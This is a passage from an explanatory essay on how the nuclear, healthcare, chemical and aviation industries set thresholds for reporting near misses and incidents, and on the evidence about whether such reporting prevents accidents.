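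On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost its feedwater at 97 percent power. The relief valve opened and stuck. The pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. They thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the valve had received the electrical signal to close. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak. About half the core melted, though the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

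As with TWA 514, people who had survived the same mistake reported it, and the organisations that heard about it failed to warn the next crew. A lower reporting threshold would not have helped, because the NRC already knew about Davis-Besse. It lacked a reliable way to pick that event out from thousands of others and send its lesson to similar plants.

During the Three Mile Island accident, the plant first phoned the NRC's regional office about three hours in and reached an answering service. The following year the NRC issued a rule on prompt notification, *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, with a dedicated telephone line and a duty officer available at all hours. The current rules on calls and written reports date from 1983.

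### Calculating how close it came

The NRC sorts reported events through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979. Analysts review the written reports and some inspection findings for events that could have led to core damage. For each candidate event, they calculate a conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core, given what had already failed.

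The calculation starts from a computer model of the plant, which sets out the paths an event such as a loss of grid power can take, depending on which safeguards work, and gives each safeguard a probability of failing. The analyst changes the model to match the event by setting the failure probability to one for equipment that failed. Equipment that worked keeps its usual probability, because a generator that started during the event might still have failed to start. The model then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.

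An invented plant makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It has two diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling pumps, and each fails 3 times in 100. If both fail, other protection, such as a pump driven by steam, fails 2 times in 100. Suppose the plant loses outside power:

| Generators | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both available | 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.02 | 1.8 in 100,000 |
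| One already out of service | 1 × 0.03 × 0.02 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Both fail to start | 1 × 1 × 0.02 | 2 in 100 |

The NRC classes an event as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in a thousand. All three events would count as precursors, but only the third would count as significant. It was over a thousand times more likely to lead to core damage than the first, even though all three might end with power restored an hour later and nobody hurt.

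The figures assume that the failures are independent, which they would not be if both generators ran on the same contaminated fuel. The NRC's models therefore include an allowance for such common-cause failures. This allowance is usually one of the harder numbers to estimate.

Analysts can also score a broken safeguard that wasn't needed while it was out of service, by working out how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that time. Suppose the invented plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year on average, and one generator is broken for 30 days without anyone noticing. The chance of losing outside power during those 30 days is about 0.0025. The broken generator raises the chance that such a loss ends in core damage by 5.82 in 10,000, the difference between the first two rows of the table. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4 in a million, so the fault just qualifies as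 a precursor. Because the score depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed, finding it after two weeks would have given about 0.7 in a million, below the cut-off.

An event came close to the upper cut-off in August 2020, when a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid. Its backup generators started, but storm debris began to clog a water system that cooled essential equipment. The NRC's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 8 in 10,000. The programme's reports up to the early 2020s describe a long-term fall in the number of precursors and no significant precursor since 2002. This trend is encouraging, but the count can also fall because reactors close or because analysts revise a model to account for a plant's new equipment.

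### Rating an event that released nothing

Outside the United States, people are more likely to hear an event described by its level on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the scale in 1990 to help explain events to the public. It runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events of no safety significance. Levels 4 and above are accidents, including Three Mile Island at level 5.

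An event that releases no radioactive material and damages nothing inside the plant is rated by how much protection remained. The rater first considers whether anything happened that required the safeguards to act, and how often a plant should expect that to happen. The rater then judges how much of the required protection was available. A routine automatic shutdown with everything else working is rated 0. An event that left no adequate protection can be rated 3, the highest level possible on these grounds alone.

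If nothing required the safeguards to operate, inadequate protection against an event that plants expect from time to time is rated as more serious than inadequate protection against an unlikely one. The rater can also raise the rating by one level if the event being rated revealed a common-cause failure or a poor safety culture.

INES needs less data than the NRC's calculation, so a country can rate an event within days, but the rating is much coarser. INES is mainly for communication. National rules, such as the American ones, determine what a plant must report.

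### The hole in the reactor lid

Davis-Besse had another problem in March 2002, when workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity beside it about the size of a football. Reactor water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through roughly 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick, designed to resist corrosion, still held back the pressure at that spot.

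If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. The emergency pumps might have replaced it at first, but the plant had other faults that could have stopped them from recirculating the water later. The NRC's analysts eventually put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made the event a significant precursor. It rated a 3 on INES.

The corrosion had been developing for years without any safety system needing to act. The signs included boric acid buildup on the lid and rust particles that repeatedly clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors. In 2001 the NRC asked plants to check for cracked nozzles, and its staff wanted the most vulnerable plants to do so by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner asked for more time, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002.

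This case illustrates the main objection to the precursor programme, that its risk estimates are only as good as the model of the plant. A model includes only the accidents its builders thought of. Before March 2002, running the Davis-Besse model would not have revealed a hole in the lid, and its low estimates would have been falsely reassuring. Human decisions are also hard to model. To score the 1977 event, an analyst would have to estimate how often operators misread a rising water level and turn off the pumps, and no test rig provides that figure.

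The programme's defenders can reply that its estimates don't need to be exact to be useful. The two cut-offs are a factor of a thousand apart, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three will rarely confuse a trivial event with a grave one. Because the programme uses similar methods for every plant, analysts can compare a broken generator in one state with a storm in another. They can also add what they learn from each unexpected event, and after 2002 they knew to take corrosion of the reactor lid seriously.

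The reply works for ranking known events, but it defends the total less well, because any event missing from the model is also missing from the total. The reporting rules help fill this gap because they don't depend on the calculation. A plant must report a seriously degraded barrier within eight hours, even if no model includes it. But that deadline starts only when someone finds the damage, and at Davis-Besse nobody had cleaned the lid well enough to see it.

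## How does healthcare decide what must be reported?

Unlike nuclear plants, hospitals harm people every day. In October 2018, about a quarter of hospital patients on Medicare, the US government's insurance mainly for people over 65, were harmed by their care, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a memo from the inspector general of the US health department. Better care could have prevented 43 percent of those events. A rule that requires reports only of actual harm therefore covers many events. But the harm is hard to notice because the patients were already ill, and a nurse who sees one getting worse may reasonably blame the disease.

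### Thresholds based on harm

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, defines a "sentinel event" as one that reaches a patient, causes death, permanent harm or severe harm, and does not stem mainly from the patient's illness. The hospital has 45 business days to analyse the event and plan its response. The commission encourages hospitals to report sentinel events to it but does not require them to.

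American states mostly rely on lists. The best known comes from the National Quality Forum, a standards body. It calls the entries serious reportable events, but most people call them never events because competent care should never produce them. The 2011 edition has 29 entries. Many require a death or serious injury, such as a patient dying from a medication error, while a few, such as surgery on the wrong body part, count whatever the outcome. As of October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report some kinds of harm, and most of them used a narrow list like this one.

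England also has never events, but defines them by the safeguard that should have worked. NHS England's *Patient safety data* calls them "wholly preventable" because national guidance already sets up strong barriers against them. An event on the list counts even if the patient was unhurt, provided it could have caused serious harm. In 2021, however, England's healthcare safety investigators argued that several events on the list had no strong barriers against them and should be removed.

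If a nurse draws up ten times the right dose of a drug but a colleague stops her before she injects it, this is not a sentinel event, and few American states would require a report.

### The Veterans Affairs matrix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former service members, scores that event by what it could have done. Its documents call a near miss a close call. A safety manager picks a severity and a likelihood, then reads off a score from 1 to 3. The grid comes from VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*:

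| Likelihood of the event at that hospital | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: may happen several times in a year | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional: may happen several times in one to two years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon: may happen some time in two to five years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote: may happen some time in five to thirty years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For patients, "catastrophic" means death or a major permanent loss of function. "Major" means a lesser permanent loss, disfigurement, a need for surgery, or a longer stay for more than three people. "Moderate" means a longer stay or more intensive care for up to three people, and "minor" events require neither. The catastrophic category also lists specific events, including surgery on the wrong patient and a haemolytic transfusion reaction, in which the body destroys donated red cells.

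A catastrophic event scores 3 in every row, even if the hospital expects only one in thirty years. A major event scores 3 if it is frequent and 2 otherwise. A moderate event scores 2 if frequent and 1 otherwise, and a minor event always scores 1. The bottom three rows are identical, so all the manager has to decide about likelihood is whether the event may happen several times a year. That is sensible, since the VA acknowledges that the likelihood will sometimes be an educated guess.

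A score of 3 leads to a root-cause analysis, in which a team traces the event back to weaknesses in equipment, procedures or staffing. *RCAs in the rehab department* notes that only events scored 3 get a full analysis. The manager scores an injury by the patient's actual condition and a near miss by its most likely "worst case", so a near miss can qualify for the same analysis as a death.

Suppose the drug is insulin, the prescription is for 5 units, and the nurse has drawn up 50:

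| What happens | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague stops the injection; manager thinks the patient would probably have died | catastrophic | 3 |
| Colleague stops the injection; manager thinks staff would have treated the low blood sugar in time | moderate | 1, or 2 if frequent |
| Nurse injects it; patient recovers after an extra night in hospital | moderate | 1, or 2 if frequent |
| Nurse injects it; patient dies | catastrophic | 3 |

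The first two rows describe the same syringe, and whether anyone investigates it properly depends on what the manager thinks could have happened later that night. The third row looks worse than the first because somebody was hurt, yet it scores lower if the manager considers only the patient's actual condition. *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (2002) describes managers weighing both actual and potential severity, which would remove this anomaly. The VA has also let hospitals review common kinds of near miss, including medication errors, in batches, so a score of 3 would not always mean that a separate team investigates this syringe.

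The matrix does not account for how much protection was left when an error was caught. A tenfold overdose gets the same score whether a pharmacist spots it or a colleague stops it at the bedside, although Europe's aviation scheme would distinguish between these cases. The advantage is that a busy manager can use the matrix in a minute. The *Safety assessment code matrix*, guidance from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, recommends that other providers use it with changes to suit their setting.

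### Near misses in Pennsylvania law

The VA's score determines what its own hospitals investigate. Pennsylvania went further in 2002 and made hospitals report near misses to the state. Its law defines a "serious event" as one that kills a patient or causes an unanticipated injury that needs more care. Hospitals must report a serious event to both the state health department and the Patient Safety Authority within 24 hours of confirming it, and must tell the patient in writing within seven days. An "incident" is an event that could have injured the patient but didn't. Hospitals report incidents only to the Authority, which studies reports and cannot punish hospitals, much as NASA cannot punish pilots. Incidents make up well over 90% of the reports the Authority receives.

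The mistake with the insulin syringe is therefore reportable in Pennsylvania. Someone still has to notice it and decide that it could have caused an injury, but the law doesn't require anyone to estimate whether the patient would have died.

The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes voluntary definitions and forms called the Common Formats, which sort events by how far the error got. If the nurse injects the 50 units of insulin, the event is an "incident", even if the patient is unharmed. If her colleague stops her, it is a near miss. It is an "unsafe condition" if the ward keeps two strengths of insulin in similar boxes in the same drawer and nobody has yet confused them. Two people filling in the form should usually agree, because whether an injection happened is a question of fact.

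Under Pennsylvania law, an event can be an "incident" only if nobody was injured. A fatal overdose is therefore not an incident there, although it is one under AHRQ's definition.

### England separates recording from investigation

Until recently, English hospitals worked under the Serious Incident Framework, which required investigations mainly on the basis of severity. An avoidable death or serious injury had to be investigated, normally within 60 working days. Hospitals spent much of their effort writing separate reports on similar falls and pressure ulcers, while an alarming near miss could easily go without a report.

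NHS England published a replacement in 2022, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Each organisation now studies its own record and writes a plan setting out which kinds of event it will investigate and how. It can examine ten similar falls together or look closely at a near miss. A never event still requires an investigation, as does a death that was more likely than not due to problems in care. Hospitals can now put effort where they expect to learn most, but they also have more say over which of their failures get a close look, so it matters a good deal who reviews the plan.

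The threshold for recording an incident is separate and very low. Staff use the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which opened in 2021 and finished replacing the old national database in hospitals in 2024. It accepts reports of anything unexpected or unintended that harmed a patient or could have done so. Anyone may use it, including patients. Recording is voluntary, except where an entry serves as a legally required notice of a death or severe harm.

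Staff and others recorded 829,300 events between January and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). Of these, 804,069 were incidents, and the rest were risks, poor outcomes and examples of good care. Recorders graded the physical harm in 739,846 incidents:

| Worst physical harm | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 473,479 | 64% |
| Low | 223,409 | 30.2% |
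| Moderate | 35,221 | 4.76% |
| Severe | 3,611 | 0.49% |
| Fatal | 4,126 | 0.56% |

NHS England left out another 64,223 incidents that probably involved no patient. Including them would raise the no-harm share to about 67 percent. A no-harm incident isn't always a near miss in AHRQ's sense, because the error may have reached a patient who escaped harm by chance.

NHS trusts, which run hospitals and ambulances, all recorded incidents that quarter, but only 9 percent of general practices did. Among trusts that run general hospitals, the rate ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 days of bed use. One hospital is unlikely to be nearly fourteen times as dangerous as another, and NHS England warns against reading the numbers that way. A high rate may reflect staff who are willing to report incidents.

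### Blood samples with the wrong name

Reports from British blood transfusion have been studied more closely. Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT), a clinician-run scheme, began collecting them in 1996. Its first annual report covered 141 cases, and in nearly half of them the patient had received the wrong blood component, according to SHOT's *Foreword* to the latest edition. Near misses are now the largest category. SHOT counts an error as a near miss if it could have led to a patient receiving the wrong blood but someone caught it before transfusion.

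For 2025, SHOT (2026) analysed 4,046 reports, of which 3,358 involved errors. Of these errors, 1,370 were near misses, and in another 295 the right patient still got the right blood despite the mistake. Together these no-harm events made up half of the errors, a share that had stayed between 51 and 57 percent every year since 2010. Serious harm from transfusion is uncommon, with about one case for every 13,500 blood components issued and one death for every 40,000, including reactions not caused by errors.

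One kind of near miss is called "wrong blood in tube". A doctor takes blood from one patient and labels the tube with another patient's name. The laboratory finds group A and prepares group A blood for the woman named on the label, who is group O. If she receives it, antibodies in her blood can destroy the donated cells, and the reaction can kill her. The laboratory can catch the mistake if it has tested her before, because the new result won't match its record. It can't catch the mistake this way if she is new to the hospital or if both patients have the same blood group. The number of mislabelled samples that laboratories catch must therefore be lower than the number they receive.

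In 2022 hospitals reported 890 of these near misses, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *Improving transfusion safety*. That year five patients received red cells of an incompatible group, and two of them died. Only one of the five cases began with a mislabelled sample, an old one that had presumably left the wrong blood group on file. In the other four, staff collected the wrong unit or gave a unit to the wrong patient.

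The most frequently reported near miss therefore accounted for only a small share of the worst outcomes. Laboratories have a good check for mislabelled samples, so they catch and report many of them. Once a unit of blood has left the laboratory, there are fewer chances to catch a mistake, so fewer near misses are counted. A hospital that set its priorities by near-miss numbers alone would concentrate on labelling, even though four of the five incompatible transfusions came from errors at a later stage.

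### How much hospitals record

The total number of near misses is unknown, because a near miss such as an overdose that is never injected often leaves no trace in the patient's notes. Harm does leave traces, and the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice used them to check whether hospitals' own systems pick up harm. Each time, it drew a random sample of Medicare patients discharged in a given October and had reviewers search their medical records for harm. It then asked the hospitals whether their systems had picked up each event.

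HHS OIG published the results in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and a 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Some of the follow-up's details come from a Fierce Healthcare news report, *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
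| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found | 302 | 299 |
| Events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Hospital had captured the event | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Hospital had not captured it | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | none listed | 16% |
| Captured events that the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Captured events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

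Hospitals had definitely captured only about a third of the events, not the half that the follow-up's title suggests. That is still a large rise from 14 percent. Some of the rise may have come from the second study counting "other surveillance systems" alongside incident reporting, since hospitals had found over half of the captured events by reviewing medical records. The hospitals answered in 2023 about patients treated in 2018, so the study cannot show how well they do now.

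Severity made little difference to whether events were reported. In the earlier study, staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. Four patients had died of bleeding after receiving blood-thinning drugs, and no reporting system had a record of these deaths. The follow-up again found that hospitals were no more likely to record the more severe events.

Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 events captured in the second study, but they reported only 5. The states should have received eight reports and received one. One of the missing cases involved a patient who died after waiting five days for surgery to remove dying bowel tissue. Staff at that hospital could not confirm whether they had reported it.

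Some in the industry reject the inspector general's definition of harm. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that it blames hospitals for the side effects of proper treatment, such as the lethargy of a patient given opioids for a broken ankle. A lower dose might have left the patient in pain, which the reviewers might not have counted. This is a fair objection to treating every event as a failure, but a less persuasive reason not to record events, because a hospital that ignores expected side effects won't notice if they become twice as common. The objection also does little to explain the missing deaths.

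### Why staff do not report

For the 2012 study, administrators explained why each of the 253 events had gone unreported. They thought staff had not seen most of these events, which made up 62 percent of all events in the study, as something to report. In some cases no error was visible, or the harm was slight, common or a known side effect. In others, symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home. The remaining unreported events, 25 percent of the total, were of a kind that staff commonly did report. Administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or had each assumed a colleague would report them. Even if staff had reported all of these remaining events, the capture rate would have been only 38 percent.

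Training made a difference. Hospitals had long campaigned against falls, and staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of infection. Nurses wrote 31 of the 40 reports, which suggests that events visible mainly to doctors are less likely to be reported.

Fear of punishment shaped the aviation rules, but it barely appears in these explanations. That may be because the inspector general asked managers, and nurses who stayed silent because they feared their manager are unlikely to have told the manager why. The study is better evidence that staff were confused about what counts as reportable than of how safe they felt reporting it.

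The confusion persisted at the follow-up. In 46 percent of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, and in nearly a fifth, the hospital did not record that kind of event as standard practice. In 2012 the inspector general had asked AHRQ and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, to draw up a list of potentially reportable events. In 2025 it asked them to agree on common definitions of harm, and that recommendation was still open in early October 2026. The inspector general also asked that Medicare's hospital surveyors give priority to how hospitals track and respond to harm. Its records have listed that request as closed and unimplemented since November 2025.

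## Do near misses predict accidents, and does reporting them prevent any?

Most of the incidents that English hospitals record harm nobody, and recording them takes a lot of staff time. This is worthwhile only if harmless events have the same causes as harmful ones and somebody acts on the reports. Most of the evidence on causes comes from factories, refineries and railways, while the evidence on how people respond to reports comes mainly from aviation and hospitals. One aviation example is the 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people even though years of data had indicated the danger.

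### The accident triangle

The idea that near misses predict accidents goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 mishaps of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. He advised companies to work on preventing the 300 no-injury mishaps, reasoning that the same measures would also prevent the major injury.

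In 1969 Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, analysed about 1.75 million reports from 297 companies. For every serious injury he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. The near-miss figure came from interviews with workers, because companies had few records of events that did no harm. Safety managers usually draw both sets of figures as a triangle, with the serious injury at the top.

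The evidence for Heinrich's ratio is weak. Nobody has found his original files, so nobody can check how he reached it. Fred Manuele, an American safety engineer, compared the editions of Heinrich's book and found that the account of the data changed but the numbers did not. Heinrich also defined major injuries broadly, including any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation office, so few of them would have been deaths.

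Even a correct ratio would not show that minor and major events share causes. RRC International's *Loss Causation and Incident Investigation*, a sample from a course for safety managers, acknowledges that the figures differ from one triangle to another and stresses that minor events always far outnumber major ones. That is true, but it would also be true if the two had no causes in common.

Suppose a refinery records 100 injuries a year, of which 98 are falls, cuts and strained backs and two come from leaks of hot or flammable liquid. A campaign for handrails and gloves halves the 98, but maintenance gets worse and injuries from leaks double to four. The refinery now records 53 injuries, 47 percent fewer than before, although an explosion has become more likely. Heinrich's advice could still be right for falls, because a fall that bruises one worker can kill another. It fails when a manager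 adds up different kinds of event and treats the total as a measure of all of them.

### Testing for shared causes

The common cause hypothesis, the claim behind the triangle, is that near misses and accidents have the same pattern of causes. It is unrelated to common-cause failure. Researchers test the hypothesis by sorting the causes of both kinds of event using one scheme and checking whether each cause appears equally often in both.

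In a 2004 paper, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared near misses on British railways with events that caused damage and events that injured or killed someone. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between the groups. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a Dutch study of trains that ran past a red signal, again found the same pattern of causes in near misses and accidents.

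These results support the hypothesis, but railways are a favourable place to test it. A driver who misses a red signal may stop in an empty junction or hit another train, often depending only on where the other train is. When luck separates a near miss from an accident, the two should have similar causes. A small sample can also fail to reveal a real difference in causes.

When a safeguard stops near misses from becoming accidents, the near misses are a biased sample of errors, because they are mostly the ones that the safeguard is good at catching. So Britain's many reports of mislabelled blood samples were a poor guide to where transfusions went wrong.

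Some researchers now state the common cause hypothesis more loosely. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) describes it as the claim that similar networks of influences may contribute to both near misses and accidents. This version fits complex events better than matching single causes, but it is harder to refute because investigators will find poor training or time pressure in almost any case.

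### What Texas City taught the chemical industry

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a distillation tower. They pumped in flammable liquid for about three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed into a vent stack and erupted from the top. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

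The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that the liquid had also risen too high during most earlier start-ups of the unit. The refinery had also had eight serious incidents involving the same vent system, and had not reported or investigated them effectively. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

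Injury rates at a refinery mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar mishaps. The eight earlier incidents were much better warnings, because they involved the same equipment. A triangle built from those incidents and the overfilled start-ups would have been useful, but BP was watching one built from injuries.

The Safety Board asked the industry to agree on better measures, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety's guide also uses:

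| Tier | What a site counts | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large releases of material, or releases that do serious harm | industry and public |
| 2 | Smaller releases | industry and public |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems, operation outside safe limits, failed inspections, minor leaks | the site and its company |
| 4 | How well routine safety work is going, such as overdue maintenance | the site and its company |

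A worker's trip on a staircase doesn't count in any tier, but an overfilled tower counts in tier 3 even if the operators drain it safely. The Texas City start-ups would therefore have produced repeated warnings.

Companies usually keep their tier 3 figures private, so neighbours and investors see spills but not the narrow escapes that come before them. Publishing the figures could mislead, because sites define their safety systems differently and a plant with more alarms can look worse than one with fewer. It would also give managers a reason to define demands on those systems narrowly. It is hard to show how well tier 3 events predict explosions, because a single refinery may run for decades without one.

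### How people interpret a lucky escape

Even a near miss with the same causes as an accident is useful only if people take it as a warning. Experiments published in 2008 by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, suggest that people often don't. The researchers asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to assess a fictional manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft after skipping some checks under time pressure.

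The manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story. In one, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in the right position for the craft to keep sending data. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position, and the craft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no problem. They rated the manager who lost the craft lower than the lucky one, although the difference in outcome depended on where the sun was.

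In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or stop and wait. Those who learned that the rover had already come through similar storms undamaged were more likely to drive, because they felt the situation was less dangerous.

Taking comfort from safe outcomes isn't always irrational. Suppose engineers put the chance of a wheel failing at 40 percent per storm, but the true figure might be 10 percent. Three safe drives in a row are about 3.4 times as likely if the chance is 10 percent as if it is 40, so anyone who doubted the engineers' figure has reason to take some comfort from them. If the 40 percent figure is well founded, the safe drives were luck and the next storm is as dangerous as the last. The mistake is to treat a few good outcomes as strong evidence, especially when nobody has checked how close the wheels came to failing.

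Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, using scenarios that included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they see it. According to the abstract Schneier quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risk. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened show the opposite effect and take more precautions. A report worded "shut-off operated normally, no spill" encourages the first view, while "only the shut-off prevented a spill" encourages the second, though both describe the same event.

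These experiments tested brief decisions about invented situations, with no careers or lives at stake. Records from airlines, which employ specialists to study near misses, provide a real-world check. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used records of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to study which kinds of experience improved safety. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They learned from near misses only when the signs of serious risk were obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016).

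Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that ones considered benign might be "slipping through the cracks". The study can't prove that an airline improved because of a particular event, since much else changed over those 18 years. Its results fit the experiments and suggest that professionals also have trouble with near misses that look like success.

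### Denmark's reporting law

The number of incidents people report depends heavily on what they expect to happen to them if they do, as Denmark's experience shows. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007). Air traffic controllers also withheld reports because they feared prosecution. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more.

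Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports now had to report, and could be fined if they didn't. In return, they received immunity for what they reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) notes that leaking a report became an offence, and that no other Danish law promises immunity for something otherwise punishable.

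Reporting rose sharply. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper presented by Denmark, puts the rise in reports about flight operations at more than 75 percent. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

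Naviair's controllers reported 40 to 50 losses of separation, in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, up from 15 the year before. If the real number did not change, controllers had previously left about two-thirds of these events unreported. Most of the other new reports must have concerned different kinds of event, many of them minor. The law introduced immunity and the duty to report together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the increase.

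The best evidence that the reports made flying safer concerns runway incursions. The regulator ran a campaign about them in autumn 2002, and analysis of the reports traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives these figures for Danish private aviation:

| Year | Reported runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
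| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The campaign probably contributed to the jump in 2003 by making pilots more likely to recognise and report an incursion. The later fall of 83 percent is more encouraging. A general decline in reporting is unlikely to explain it, because the regulator was still receiving an average of about 3,700 reports a year. Fewer training flights at that airport could explain part of the fall. There was no comparison airport, and the figures count incursions rather than collisions, so they support the law but don't establish whether it prevented any accidents.

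### More danger or more candour?

The number of reports depends on both how many events happen and what share of them people report, so a rise in reports doesn't show on its own whether a workplace has become more dangerous or safer. Suppose an airport receives 20 reports one year and 40 the next. If staff reported a fifth of all events in both years, events doubled from 100 to 200. But if the share they reported rose from a fifth to half, events fell from 100 to 80.

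Switzerland faced this problem in 2024, when losses of separation rose again. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, attributed the increase to more reports from controllers at Zurich and partly to a new category for aircraft flying too close to the turbulence behind a larger one. But the count rose even without the new category. More reporting at Zurich may explain the rest, though assuming so is risky because almost any increase could be explained that way.

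A falling count is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that people are reporting less, not that fewer incidents are happening. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after seeing a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, where the judges found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control, blamed the case for a 50 percent fall in Dutch incident reports.

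The solution is to measure events in ways that don't depend on people reporting them. Radar can be used to count losses of separation between aircraft, just as the US health department's inspector general used medical records to find harm that hospitals had missed. Comparing an independent count with the number of reports shows how complete the reporting is. Where no independent count exists, an organisation can at least avoid rewarding managers for low numbers of reports, which they can achieve by discouraging reporting.

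### What reporting has changed in hospitals

Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly because it seemed to have helped aviation. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviews the evidence on whether it works in hospitals. The review covers 43 studies, mostly American and British, published between 1999 and early 2014. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, and 35 looked at what changed as a result of reports.

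The comparisons gave mixed results. In an Australian intensive care unit where senior doctors encouraged reporting, staff reports revealed more preventable incidents than a review of medical records, and cost less. They also included near misses, which the records did not contain. At an English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to the operating theatre that were documented in the records. Across the eight studies, the reviewers found no firm evidence that reporting works better than other methods.

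Some of the 35 studies reported real improvements. One hospital began having two people check medicines before dispensing them, and medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. An Australian hospital noticed problems with colonoscopy sedation and with an anaesthetic gas, wrote guidelines for both, and saw significantly fewer adverse events during those procedures. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, a surgical unit gave "good catch" awards to staff who reported and helped to prevent hazards. Improvements linked to 25 of the 29 awards were still in place when the study was published. The unit was running several other safety projects at the same time, so the researchers could not say which had changed its safety culture.

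Overall, Stavropoulou and colleagues found some changes to equipment and procedures, but little evidence that patient outcomes improved or that managers changed how they ran things. This doesn't show that reporting fails, because many of the studies described a single department's efforts with no comparison group, and several reported a new policy without checking whether patients were safer. The studies that reported success had the same weakness, and some treated a fall in the number of reports as proof of improvement.

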